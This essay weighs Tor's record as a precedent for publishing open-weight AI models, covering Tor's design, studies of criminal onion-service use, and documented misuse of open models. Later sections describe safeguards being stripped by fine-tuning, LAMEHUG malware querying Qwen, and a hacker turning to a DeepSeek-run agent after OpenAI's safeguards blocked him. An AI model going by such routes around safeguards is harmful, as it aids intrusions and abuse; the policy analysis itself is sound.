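# Tor as a precedent for releasing capable open-weight AI models

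## Tor, open-weight models and the argument from one to the other

Tor is a free anonymity network that hides users' locations from the sites they visit and hides which sites they visit from their internet providers. It is dual-use, meaning that its ordinary functions serve both protective and harmful purposes. Journalists, dissidents and people tired of commercial tracking use the same software as drug dealers and people who exchange child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Tor's maintainers deliberately designed the network so that they cannot tell these users apart, and they have kept it open to everyone since 2002.

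An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer, like Tor's, cannot choose who uses it. Arguments for releasing capable models openly often resemble the arguments for keeping Tor open, and Tor has been running long enough to check how those arguments turned out. Whether the result applies to AI depends first on how the two technologies work.

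### How Tor works

Tor grew out of US military research. In 1995 David Goldschlag, Michael Reed and Paul Syverson of the US Naval Research Laboratory asked whether two parties could connect over the internet without revealing who was talking to whom, even to someone monitoring the network. They developed onion routing, which sends traffic through several servers and encrypts it at each step. Roger Dingledine, a recent MIT graduate, joined Syverson in the early 2000s and named the project Tor, for "The Onion Routing". His classmate Nick Mathewson joined soon after. According to the Tor Project's *History*, the network went live in October 2002, with its code under a free licence, and had about a dozen volunteer servers by the end of 2003.

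A navy laboratory released Tor to the public because its researchers wanted a large volume of innocuous traffic in which to hide the navy's own, according to the criminologist Ben Collier's *Infrastructural power*, a study based on interviews with 26 members of the Tor community. If only the navy had used the network, anyone who connected would have identified themselves as navy. The same logic still holds for everyone on Tor, since the larger and more varied the group of users, the less an observer can infer about any one of them.

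Volunteers run the servers, called relays, that pass the traffic along. An ordinary connection goes through three relays, which the Tor Project's *types of relays* lists in order as guard, middle and exit. The user's software wraps each message in three layers of encryption, and each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the message next. The guard's operator can therefore see the user's internet address but not the destination. The middle relay's operator sees only the other two relays. The exit relay connects to the ordinary internet, so its operator can see the destination (and any content that the user has not separately encrypted) but not who sent the request.

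The request appears to the website to come from the exit relay, so complaints about abuse go to the relay's operator, who did not send the traffic and cannot identify who did. The Tor Project advises people not to run exit relays from home and prefers operators backed by an institution, such as a university or a library.

Browsing through an exit relay hides the visitor only. The website itself is an ordinary one with an ordinary address. An onion service is a website or other service reachable only through Tor, and its location stays hidden too, from its visitors and from Tor's maintainers. A newspaper that wants anonymous tips can set one up with SecureDrop, a whistleblowing platform. The connection then takes shape in several steps:

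1. The newspaper's server picks a few relays as introduction points and keeps connections open to them. Each connection runs through a chain of relays, so the introduction points do not learn where the server is.
2. The server publishes a signed list of its introduction points inside the Tor network. The service's address is a long string that doubles as its public cryptographic key, so anyone who has the address can fetch the list and check the signature.
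3. The visitor's software picks another relay as a meeting place and sends word of it, with a one-time secret, through an introduction point.
4. The server connects to the meeting place through relays of its own choosing.

The finished connection has six relays, three from each side, and none is an exit relay, according to the Tor Project's guide to the protocol. *Tor* (Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, 2004), which introduced the present design, described both these location-hidden services and configurable exit policies, the published rules in which relay operators set the outside destinations and kinds of traffic their relays will serve. An exit operator can therefore refuse to carry traffic to a particular public website. Operators have no equivalent way to refuse traffic to an onion service, which is why drug markets as well as newspapers moved there.

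### Who runs Tor, who pays for it and who uses it

The Tor Project, a US nonprofit since 2006, writes the software but does not run the network. Its *Consensus Health* page showed 9,414 relays running on 16 November 2026. In early December the *Tor Network Health Dashboard*, which a relay operator publishes at nothingtohide.nl, listed 10,322 relays, of which 485 were offline and 2,891 were exits. The relays were in 78 countries, but those in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States provided about two thirds of the network's capacity as Tor weights it.

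Tor's directory authorities are a few trusted servers that vote on which relays belong to the network. If no one decided this, an attacker could steer users onto a private set of hostile relays. The Tor Project's *Introducing Bastet, Our New Directory Authority* explains that the authorities' details are built into the Tor software and that they vote every hour. Nine of them were voting in October 2026, on host networks in six countries, and nothingtohide.nl's *Directory Authorities by Network Health* gives the threshold for admitting a relay as five votes. The Tor Project's *Directory authority expectations* limits the organisation's employees and board members to a small minority of the operators, so that it never gains the power to unmask users. The authorities can remove a relay that endangers users, but they do not vote on users or websites.

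The US government has long been the largest funder. In the year to June 2024 it supplied 35% of the organisation's revenue, which was about $7.3 million, down from a 53.5% share two years earlier. Most of the government money came through the State Department's bureau for democracy and human rights. Corporations and other nonprofits gave 22%, foundations 19%, individuals 16% and Sweden's aid agency, Sida, nearly 8%, according to the Tor Project's *Transparency, Openness, and Our 2023-2024 Financials*. US funding has since become less dependable. TechRadar's *Forget big donors* (2026) describes US funding for internet freedom as "effectively gutted" in 2025, with many programmes cut permanently.

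Because Tor's users are anonymous, the Tor Project counts them indirectly. Users' software regularly requests the current list of relays, and the project's *Users* page uses the number of requests to estimate how many people are connected. The estimate leaves out people who connect through bridges, which are unlisted relays for places where governments block the listed ones. *Tor is Powered by you* (arturom, 2026), a fundraising post on the project's blog, uses this method and reports an average of more than four million people connected at any given moment from January to September 2026. Other methods of counting have produced higher totals, so the figure is only a rough guide to the network's scale.

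### What a developer gives away with the weights

Weights are numbers, set during training, that determine what output a model produces from a given input. Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives files of these numbers, often with documentation and sometimes with code or training data. To run the model, the user loads the weights into software on a local machine or rented servers, so the prompts and answers need not reach the developer. *Background*, a chapter in a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that hospitals and banks value this because they can use a model without sharing confidential data with the company that made it.

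The user can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new examples to adjust its weights. This takes far less money, skill and computing power than training from scratch. One group used fine-tuning to adapt a model to the language and culture of Taiwan. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Whoever removes them can then share the altered model with others.

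With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers, and users send prompts through a website or a programming interface. Every request passes through a control point, a place in a system where someone can observe, refuse or stop a use. People can still get around a closed model's safeguards with carefully worded prompts, and some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, which can also weaken safeguards. But the company can watch for such abuse, close an account or withdraw the model.

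A developer that has published its weights cannot do any of these things. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server. No hosting site could have recalled it. Very large models are a partial exception, since most people need a commercial data centre to run them and its operator will respond to a legal demand.

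So neither Tor's maintainers nor the publisher of a model can pick their users. But a downloaded model keeps working without anything further from its developer, while Tor is a service that works only as long as thousands of people keep running relays, a handful of authorities keep voting and developers keep repairing the software, and all of them could stop tomorrow.

### The argument for keeping Tor open

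Tor's defenders rarely lay out their whole case in one place. The following version combines what the maintainers publish with what they told Collier.

1. Tor does much good, and the good depends on access for everyone.
2. Tor's maintainers cannot exclude criminals without destroying that good.
3. Criminals without access to Tor would mostly use something else.
4. Investigation, and law aimed at conduct, can deal with the crime that remains.
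5. The harm is bounded and recoverable.

Therefore Tor's maintainers should keep it open to everyone.

There is plenty of testimony and some data on the good that Tor does. pavel (2026), in *The future of private browsing...according to Tor users!*, reports on a Tor Project survey that more than 50,000 people completed. Of these, 53% used Tor Browser to avoid surveillance by their internet provider and 44% to get around government censorship. More than one in five said that their online activity could expose them to criminalization or violence. Respondents were self-selected, and people who run drug markets had little reason to take part, so these percentages describe only those who answered and don't establish how much of Tor's use is benign. The second half of the premise, about access for everyone, rests on the fact that each additional user makes it harder to single out a dissident.

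The claim that exclusion would destroy the good follows from Tor's design. To refuse criminals, the maintainers would have to learn who their users are or what they are doing, and any tool that revealed this about a drug dealer would also reveal it about a journalist. The maintainers would also have to decide whose laws apply. Developers pointed out to Collier that gay rights activism, one of the things Tor is for, is a crime in some countries.

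The Tor Project's *Doesn't Tor enable criminals to do bad things?* argues that criminals have other options and that taking Tor away therefore "seems unlikely" to stop them. This is a prediction of substitution, meaning that offenders would switch to another means if one were unavailable. Evidence could confirm or refute this prediction, but the piece gives no figures for it.

The premise about investigation fits the views of many people whom Collier describes as holding the engineers' outlook. They favoured targeted police powers but opposed automated surveillance of everybody and unelected people building social control into software. Police officers also use Tor to visit criminal sites without showing where they are connecting from.

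Nobody in the Tor community seems to argue for the fifth premise, probably because it hardly seems to need saying. The argument fails without it, though, and some notation shows why. Let *B* be the good that closing Tor would destroy, *H* the harm that occurs with Tor open, and *H*₀ the harm that would occur with Tor closed. The difference *H* − *H*₀ is the marginal harm. Keeping Tor open is better than closing it if

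*B* > *H* − *H*₀.

Substitution raises *H*₀ towards *H*. Good police work lowers *H* without changing *B*. Because Tor cannot exclude criminals, a filtered Tor is not a possible compromise, and the only choices are open and closed. Even if all of this is true, the inequality can fail if *H* includes a small chance of an enormous loss. Suppose that misuse of some tool carried a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a loss ten thousand times as large as the tool's yearly benefit. The expected yearly loss would be ten times the benefit, but in nearly every year nobody would notice anything wrong. The word "recoverable" also requires that people can still correct the mistake if the tool turns out to be one.

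### From Tor to model weights

The transfer claim is that open-weight models satisfy the same five premises as Tor, so anyone who accepts the conclusion for Tor should accept it for these models. Applied to open-weight models, the first premise is that published weights do much good because anyone may have them. The second is that a developer cannot keep the weights from ill-intentioned people without withholding them from everyone. The third is that people without access to an open model would turn to closed models, older open ones or a search engine. The fourth is that the law can punish fraud or a break-in regardless of the software used. The fifth is that no misuse will do irreparable damage.

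Defenders of open weights make similar arguments, especially about substitution. When NTIA invited comments for its 2024 report, the software platform GitHub asked that any evidence of danger from open models be judged against a baseline of what closed models, books and internet searches already offer, and found that the available evidence did not justify restrictions. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, wanted the baseline to include smaller models too, because their spread would be much harder to control. Databricks, a data company, thought the benefits were large enough to allow open weights "even at the frontier level". All three were judging the models of early 2024.

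NTIA agreed that marginal harm was the right measure but cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It also noted that evidence of a model's risks may appear only after its release. Together these points expose a weakness in the substitution premise as it applies to weights. If the baseline for each new model includes every model already released, each release can look nearly harmless compared with the one before, even as the releases together greatly increase what the public can do. Tor has changed much less in what it enables people to do, so its defenders never had to face this problem.

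The claim about universal access also means something different for open-weight models. Tor protects each user better when many people use it, whereas a downloaded model works just as well if nobody else downloads it. The case for giving a model to everyone therefore needs a different reason.

Few writers compare Tor directly with model weights. Most who want a precedent cite the encryption disputes of the 1990s, in which the US government tried to restrict strong cryptography. Tor's own developers like to compare Tor with encryption. One told Collier that Tor stood roughly where web encryption had stood in 2001, when people still asked what anyone who used it had to hide. But Tor has an advantage over encryption as a test of the five premises. Encryption is now in nearly everything, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the internet at large. Tor is small enough that researchers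 can count its users and criminal sites, and that courts have dealt with its operators by name.

An argument from precedent holds that a new decision should match an old one because the reasons for the old one also apply to the new case. When the argument works, anyone who accepts Tor but opposes open weights must point to a relevant difference between them. One real difference is enough to defeat the argument, provided it concerns a premise that the conclusion needs. If the argument fails, publishing weights may still be right, but its defenders must make the case without relying on Tor.

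The argument also assumes that keeping Tor open was right, which Tor's survival doesn't prove. Its survival shows that its harms never led the governments with power over it to shut it down. But the United States paid for much of Tor and had its own uses for it, while the people hurt most by crime on Tor had no say. A harmful tool can survive under such conditions, just as a censor can block a valuable one. Judging whether the decision was right requires a comparison with what would have happened if Tor had closed or taken a different form, which nobody has observed.

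"Keeping Tor open" also covers more than one decision. A core contributor told Collier they were not a fan of onion services and doubted that we live in a world where these services "would save the planet". Someone with that view can defend anonymous browsing without reservation and still think Tor's maintainers made a mistake with onion services.

Tor's survival is weakest as evidence for the premise that the harm is bounded. Even if Tor has contributed to no catastrophe in its 24 years, a tool with a 3% chance of causing one each year would have about an even chance of the same record. People are confident about Tor mostly because they understand what it does, which is to carry messages and hide where they come from. For a model that can write software or explain a laboratory procedure, that understanding has to come from studying the model.

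## How much of Tor's use is criminal

Estimates of the criminal share of Tor's use run from under 7% to over 80%, mainly because some researchers counted onion sites while others counted requests for those sites, searches or people. Most of the research concerns onion services, where researchers can read what a site offers. Ordinary browsing through exit relays is much harder to study, although it makes up nearly all of Tor's traffic. In a 2014 statement on the Tor Project's blog, Roger Dingledine put onion services at 1.5% of the total.

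### What onion sites contain

Moore and Rid (2016), in *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet*, found illicit material on 57% of the onion sites they could classify, a figure that has been widely reported. They ran a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, for five weeks. It started from the lists of two search engines for onion sites and saved up to 100 pages from each site. Moore sorted 600 documents by hand under headings such as drugs and finance, and an algorithm trained on his choices sorted the rest. According to Motherboard's *Study Claims Dark Web Sites Are Most Commonly Used for Crime*, the crawler found 5,205 live sites, of which Moore and Rid could classify 2,723, and 1,547 of those hosted illicit material. When Moore checked 50 sites at random, he found two in the wrong category.

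The main weakness is that 2,482 live sites were not classified. The algorithm set aside pages that were empty or had fewer than 50 words, so the purpose of those sites is unknown. If all of them were harmless, the illicit share of live sites would be 30%. The crawler also could not find sites that nobody links to. About 35,000 onion addresses existed at the time, though some belonged to chat servers and other services that are not websites. Moore told Motherboard that he and Rid made no claims about "the entire contents of Tor" and had looked at what most users could reasonably find. Kate Krauss, the Tor Project's spokesperson, replied that their conclusions about the value of onion services went beyond their results, since people use these services for many purposes.

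Copied sites also distort surveys of onion services. Mascherari Press' *OnionScan Report* (2016) rescanned about 8,000 onion services from another survey, which had put illegal content at 52%. About 2,000 were online consistently enough to scan, and 29% of those had a front page identical to another site's. Some of the copies were scams that imitated a well-known site to take its customers' money. Others belonged to a single market that used several addresses to spread its traffic, so the survey counted one market with four addresses as four criminal sites. Copying seems to be even more common now. *Snorkeling in dark waters* (Rodríguez Barredo-Valenzuela, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) crawled more than 25,000 onion sites and found that about 82% of the content was copies.

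The largest study of CSAM on onion sites had to deal with the same problem. Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, collected text from 176,683 onion domains between 2018 and 2023 and concluded that about a fifth of onion websites share CSAM. They did not classify all 176,683. For each year they drew a random sample of 10,000 domains for automated classification and read the text of another 1,000 themselves. The samples that they read give these shares:

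| Year | Domains sharing CSAM |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.0% |
| 2019 | 10.8% |
| 2020 | 19.0% |
| 2021 | 27.2% |
| 2022 | 19.5% |
| January 2023 | 22.1% |

So the figure of a fifth applies to the later years, and the share in 2018 was less than half that. The share could have risen because there were more abuse sites, because other sites disappeared, or because the people who run abuse sites made more copies of them.

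Counting copies of the same website can distort estimates of how many sites share CSAM. In a December 2022 test, a simple keyword search for CSAM matched 2,642 of 10,000 domains, or 26%. After the researchers removed duplicates, it matched 306 of the remaining 2,142 websites, or 14%. They then read sites to estimate the search's errors. About 20 of the 306 matches were wrong, and about 6% of the sites without a match did share CSAM. Adding the 286 correct matches to the roughly 110 missed sites puts the share of distinct websites with CSAM at about 18.5%.

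Nurmi and colleagues analysed only text, not images, for legal and ethical reasons. Their automated methods therefore miss sites that describe their contents in coded language and wrongly include some directories that only link to abuse sites. Their three methods gave estimates between 16.2% and 23.8% for 2023. They acknowledge that their crawler also favoured sites with many links and many addresses.

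Nobody can turn these shares into a reliable number of sites. The Tor Project counted 693,683 onion addresses on 1 January 2023, but a fifth of that figure would not be a meaningful count of sites, because many addresses host no website and many others are very short-lived. In *The darknet's smaller than we thought*, Owenson, Cortes and Lewman tested 352 onion services from the moment they appeared on the network. About 30% never answered, and fewer than half still answered a day later. The Tor Project's figure includes every address that appears within 24 hours, so the researchers concluded that it overstates the number of working services at least twofold.

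### What visitors request and search for

A count of sites treats a forum with one visitor the same as a forum with 100,000, so Owen and Savage (2015), in *The Tor Dark Net*, tried to measure popularity as well. For six months they ran 40 of the relays that give out onion services' lists of introduction points, and they recorded how often visitors' software requested each list, without learning who the visitors were. Near the end they crawled the sites and classified them by hand. Drug sites were the largest category, by a small margin. Sites whose titles indicated sexual abuse, typically of minors, made up 2% of the sites but received more than 80% of the requests. One abuse site received about 168,000 requests a day, while the drug market Silk Road received about 8,000.

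When Owen presented these results in 2014, Nick Mathewson replied in the Tor Project's *Some thoughts on Hidden Services* that requests are a poor guide to the number of users. A visitor's software stores a service's details for a while, so someone who spends hours on one site makes about one request, whereas someone who spends a second on each of 100 sites makes about 100. Bugs in older versions of Tor also caused many repeated requests for sites that were offline or unreliable. A very large number of requests probably came from automated programs, perhaps including scanners run by anti-abuse organisations.

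Mathewson imagined 100 people who buy Cuban cigars twice a month and 10 conspiracy theorists who spend hours every day on several dozen short-lived forums. If each theorist visits 36 forums a day and each cigar purchase takes one request, the theorists would make 10,800 requests in a 30-day month and the cigar buyers would make 200. The theorists would be 9% of the people but make 98% of the requests.

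Dingledine added that nearly all the sites had disappeared by the time Owen scanned them, so the percentages describe only the sites that lasted. Owen and Savage answered some of these objections in their paper. They argued that police programs could not explain the result, because a program that visits a site repeatedly usually produces only one request in 24 hours, and even daily visits by every national police force would add little. They also saw no sign of anyone flooding the relays with requests. But they, too, urged extreme caution in using the figure to estimate the number of users.

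If abuse sites had only 2% of the visitors, matching their share of sites, each of those visitors must have generated about 200 times as many requests as a visitor to other sites to produce the 80% figure. If each generated 10 times as many, abuse sites still had about 29% of the visitors. The true ratio is unknown, but a large correction would overturn only the 80% figure, not the finding that these sites attracted far more interest than their number suggests.

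Later data confirm that raw request counts are an unreliable measure of visits. For *Evaluating Onion Address Collection Methods*, Höller and Mayrhofer (2025) ran 50 relays throughout 2024 and received about 704 million requests for onion services' details. Only 214 million succeeded. The rest led to no visit because the services had published no details. Researchers can no longer repeat Owen and Savage's study in its original form, because since 2021 Tor has used only a type of onion address that prevents relays from learning which services they hold details for. Researchers must first find the addresses elsewhere.

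Search records offer another way to estimate demand. Nurmi and colleagues analysed all 239 million queries entered between February 2018 and February 2023 into Ahmia, a search engine for onion sites that Nurmi runs. They found that 6.7% of queries explicitly sought CSAM. They also grouped the queries into 110 million sessions by linking each query to any that followed within five minutes, and 11.1% of sessions included at least one query that explicitly sought CSAM.

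Neither percentage is a share of people, since one persistent user can produce hundreds of sessions. The count misses vaguely worded searches and people who already know an address and don't need to search for it. Ahmia was also already removing CSAM from its results and directing people who searched for it to sources of help, which may have sent some of them elsewhere. *Tor network research raised an early alarm* (2025), Tampere University's press release about the study, reports that 11% of "search queries on Tor" sought CSAM, but that figure is the share of sessions on a single search engine.

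### How many people visit onion services

In *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020) used data from the relays where people enter Tor to estimate the share of users in each country who connected to onion services. They treated these connections as a sign of probably harmful use, and visits to the ordinary web as a sign of probably beneficial use. On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of users connected to onion services. Based on Freedom House's ratings of political freedom, the share was 7.8% in free countries, 6.7% in partly free countries and 4.8% in countries that were not free.

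Lindner reports in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* that Iran, Russia and China had very large numbers of Tor users, the overwhelming majority of whom went to the ordinary web. The United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands also had many users, and a somewhat larger share of them visited onion services. Lindner concludes that the potential harms fall mostly on affluent, free countries, while people under repressive governments get a disproportionate share of the benefits. If so, a free country would find a worse balance of good and harm if it counted only its own residents than if it also counted Iranians. The difference between the two groups of countries is modest, though, since even in free countries more than 92% of users stayed on the ordinary web.

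The study's weakness is that the researchers never saw what anyone did. Krauss's objection to Moore and Rid, that onion services have many uses, applies more strongly here because Moore and Rid had at least read the sites. Höller and Mayrhofer report that about 13% of successful requests in 2024 went to onion services that run Bitcoin or other cryptocurrency nodes, which are legal in most countries. Another 12% or so went to services whose operators had obtained public security certificates, which people hiding from prosecution are unlikely to do. They suggest that almost 25% of onion service use is therefore arguably legal, but say this needs closer analysis. The legal status of the remaining 75% is unknown, so it would be a mistake to count all of it as criminal.

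The 6.7% figure can also understate criminal use, because people can commit fraud or harass others on ordinary websites through an exit relay. Lindner accepts that some onion sites are harmless and that some ordinary websites are harmful. The true share of criminal use could therefore be higher or lower than 6.7%.

Most onion sites could be illicit even while most Tor users stay away from them. If four million people are connected at once, a round figure based on the Tor Project's estimate for 2026, and 6.7% of them are using onion services, that is 268,000 people. Even if 57% of onion sites were illicit, as in Moore and Rid's sample, and all 268,000 people were visiting those sites, the other 93.3% of Tor's users would be doing something else. If a quarter of onion service use is legal and people divide in the same way, about 201,000 people, or 5% of all users, are visiting sites that may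 be illicit.

A daily average cannot prove the stronger claim that most users *never* visit an onion site. If the same 6.7% of users visit onion services every day, the other 93.3% never do. But if each user has a 6.7% chance of visiting each day, independently of other days, about seven in eight will visit at least once within a month. The actual pattern is probably somewhere in between.

### How much abuse material investigators have found

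Child-protection groups count child sexual abuse material (CSAM) instead of estimating what share of Tor's use is criminal. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *CSAM distribution on Tor is not inevitable* gives totals from Project Arachnid, a system that has searched the web and onion services for known abuse images since 2017. It has found 44,336 onion services that hosted CSAM directly, with 2,853,485 images and videos on them. It has also found more than 29.9 million confirmed or suspected CSAM images and videos on the ordinary web that people could reach through onion services. Users of Tor forums post links to collections on ordinary file-hosting sites.

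Abuse forums need Tor to hide their members, but most of the files that Project Arachnid found through them were on companies' servers outside Tor. The ordinary web held more than ten times as much of this material as onion services did. Studies of what onion sites host therefore miss much of the material shared through these forums.

The Centre says that its totals include only what it could find with limited resources and that the true number is unknown. Such counts are also unstable. In 2024, as part of a campaign for the Tor Project to act against these sites, the Centre sent it notices identifying 17,101 onion services hosting CSAM from 25 June to 9 August and 30,536 in the next 45 days. The number of services rose by 79%, but the number of images and videos rose by only 27%. An operator can add addresses much faster than new material, so the number of services is a poor measure of how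 much abuse material is available.

SafeHorizon, an EU project that monitors the distribution of CSAM, detected 50,000 onion domains distributing it in 2025 and reported them to law enforcement, according to Tampere University. This is more than the Canadian Centre has found since 2017, but the difference may reflect wider searching or more copies of the same sites. The same caution applies here because the figure does not show how many separate sites or operators there were.

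The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and reports abuse imagery, has a far smaller total. Its *Commercial Dark Web URL Analysis* lists 705 dark web addresses in 2025, up from 531 in 2024. Analysts judged that 607 of the 705 (86%) offered the imagery for sale. The IWF gives priority to the ordinary web, where it has a better chance of getting material removed. SafeHorizon's total for the same year is about 70 times as large, but the difference reflects how hard each organisation looked, and for what, more than how much there was to find.

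Records from a single site can give a better idea of how many people are involved. Kidflix, a subscription service for CSAM that police seized in 2025, had 72,000 videos and 1.8 million user accounts, according to Tampere University. One person can open several accounts, and accounts accumulate over time, so this does not mean 1.8 million active users. But if one account in ten belonged to a distinct person, the site would still have had 180,000 users.

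### How much protective use there is

No one has produced comparable counts of the people Tor protects. Most of them browse the ordinary web, where a request for a news site looks the same whether it comes from a dissident, an office worker or a drug dealer. As the nearest proxy, Jardine, Lindner and Owenson found that about 95% of Tor users in unfree countries go to the ordinary web on an average day. Many of these people are presumably getting around censorship, but nobody knows how many, or how many would be in danger without Tor.

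Protective onion services are easier to find when their operators want visitors. A crawl of more than 25,000 onion sites also found copies of legitimate news sites, secure communication platforms and privacy tools, according to UC3M's *Spanish researchers conduct the largest-ever survey of the tor network* (2026). Höller and Mayrhofer found 4,044 ordinary websites that advertise their own onion versions, which received almost 4% of successful requests in 2024. Owen and Savage found a "minuscule" number of requests for whistleblowing sites compared with abuse sites, but a source may need to visit only once to send a newspaper an important document.

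Other protective services are deliberately hard to find. A drug market advertises its address to attract customers, while a group of dissidents shares its address privately, so a crawler will find the market and miss the dissidents. Höller and Mayrhofer cite the messaging applications Cwtch and Briar as examples of onion services that researchers are unlikely to find. Crawlers also miss the most secretive criminals. When Owenson and colleagues simulated a crawl from public lists, it missed more than half of the sites they knew about, including several child abuse sites and servers that controlled networks of infected computers.

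It is uncertain whether the hidden part is large enough to change the overall picture. In Owenson and colleagues' simulation, 98% of requests went to sites the crawler could reach, which suggests that sites of any kind beyond its reach see little use. But Höller and Mayrhofer, using 482,614 addresses from many sources, could match only 66% of successful requests to an address. The other third went to services they could not identify, and the data don't show whether those services protect people or harm them.

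### What a percentage can settle

There is no evidence that most Tor users are criminals, and the best estimate is that fewer than one in ten use onion services on a given day. No count supports the claim that onion services mainly serve dissidents and journalists. One could reasonably conclude from these numbers that anonymous browsing is easier to defend than onion services.

Whether Tor does more good than harm depends on the amount of good that closing it would destroy (*B*) and the marginal harm (*H* − *H*₀), and a percentage measures neither. In the example above, the 5% of users who may be visiting illicit sites are about 201,000 people, and a small fraction of them could do terrible damage to children. Shares can also change when harm does not. If another four million people started using Tor to avoid advertisers, and none of them visited an onion site, the share of users on onion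 services would fall from 6.7% to about 3.4%, but just as many people would be downloading abuse images. Absolute counts like the Canadian Centre's come closer to measuring *H*, but they do not measure *H*₀, because they cannot show how much of the same material would circulate if Tor closed.

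## What open-weight models have been misused for, and how bad it could get

Researchers know even less about how people use open-weight models than about how people use Tor. Offenders make CSAM with modified image models, and attackers have used open-weight language models in real intrusions, but nobody knows how often. The evidence for the largest possible harms comes from laboratory tests rather than crimes.

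### Why nobody can count the uses of a downloaded model

Researchers can measure some Tor activity because its traffic crosses relays, but a model running on someone's own computer doesn't need to connect to any other machine. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that such use goes unrecorded. Users can also disable watermarks, which are hidden signals in a model's output that could help investigators trace it.

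Downloads are easier to count but are a poor guide to misuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that one of OpenAI's open-weight models had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. A download shows only that a person or program copied some files, not whether anyone ran the model or what they did with it. The count also misses copies that people share privately.

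Even when a model's purpose is fairly clear, the number of downloads is a poor guide to the amount of harm. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 public variants of image models that people had adapted to depict particular real people. Users had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022. Those downloads could have led to 150 million harmful images if one in ten produced 100, or to 150,000 if one in a thousand produced 10.

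When people use an open-weight model through a company's online service, the company may have a record of it. Investigators are therefore more likely to find misuse there than misuse of a model run privately, so the documented cases are not a representative sample.

### Abuse imagery and deepfakes

The clearest evidence of criminal use concerns child sexual abuse material. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw.

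The growth rate depends heavily on what one counts. The total number of images and videos rose by only 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the two years' totals are comparable, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third while videos multiplied. Over the same period, the number of reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can lead to a single image or to hundreds.

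AI-generated images were still only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. But IWF analysts see only part of what exists, because offenders can make and store images offline and share them through encrypted channels.

These crimes are confirmed in the sense that trained analysts judged the material illegal under UK law, but the analysts did not establish which model produced each image. Files sometimes contain details of the software that made them, but offenders can remove these. The evidence that the models are mostly open comes from what offenders discuss and share. The IWF calls open-source systems offenders' "tool of choice" because they run locally and nobody moderates the requests. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 separate models on one dark web forum, including some that offenders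 had trained to depict known victims. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM, but they rely partly on the IWF's earlier work, so this is not independent confirmation.

The IWF saw some of these offenders' forums ban members who tried to use company-run models, for fear that the companies would trace them. An open-weight image model lets offenders make the material without being visible to the developer. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) dates the "significant step-change" in misuse to the release of open-source image models in 2021 and 2022, which made such misuse possible for people without technical skills.

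For deepfakes of adults, the models are known to be open-weight. Hawkins and colleagues examined variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open-weight image models. In a detailed sample of 2,000 deepfake variants, 96% were made to depict women. Many had labels suggesting sexual use, although the hosting sites' rules forbade it. The researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and could not see what other people had generated, so their study documents a large supply of tools but not the number of offences.

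The charity IWF received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from British under-18s who believed that someone had faked a nude or sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to its *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The reports cover ordinary photo editing as well as AI, and they don't show whether an open-weight model was involved.

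### Fraud and impersonation

Evidence on fraud is much weaker. De Gregorio writes that criminals could use open-weight models for convincing phishing emails, fake profiles and imitated voices on the phone, but he presents these as potential uses, not as cases. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have identified open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. A model built for fraud is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that anyone lost money.

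The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that fraud with open-weight models is rare. A person who receives an email impersonating their bank usually can't tell whether a criminal, a closed model or an open one wrote it, and police can prosecute the fraud without finding out. For now, any estimate of the share of fraud that open-weight models have caused would be a guess.

### Malware and intrusions

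In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found that attackers had used an open-weight language model against Ukrainian officials. The attackers sent phishing emails containing LAMEHUG, a program that steals information. The program sent written descriptions of tasks to the model and received commands to run on the victim's computer. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) describes it as the first known malware to use a language model directly in its attack. According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, the model was Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Ukrainian team linked the attack to the Russian group APT28 with "moderate" confidence.

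But the malware accessed the model through Hugging Face's online service, so the attack depended on a company that could have refused the requests. The case shows that attackers used an open-weight model, but not that they needed one they could run privately.

A 2026 campaign raises the same difficulty. A hacker in China used an AI agent, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to look for targets and attack them automatically. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its leading models, but the hacker used the company's own online service. The agent's two recorded attempts to break in failed because the targets lacked the settings that the attacks required. Using conventional methods, the hacker separately took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned this from the hacker's working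 files, which the agent had accidentally put on the open internet.

In a few minutes, the model narrowed down a list of thousands of systems, work that Unit 42 estimates would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. The hacker also tried OpenAI's tools, but their safeguards blocked requests that broke OpenAI's rules, and the company disabled an account it believes was connected with the campaign.

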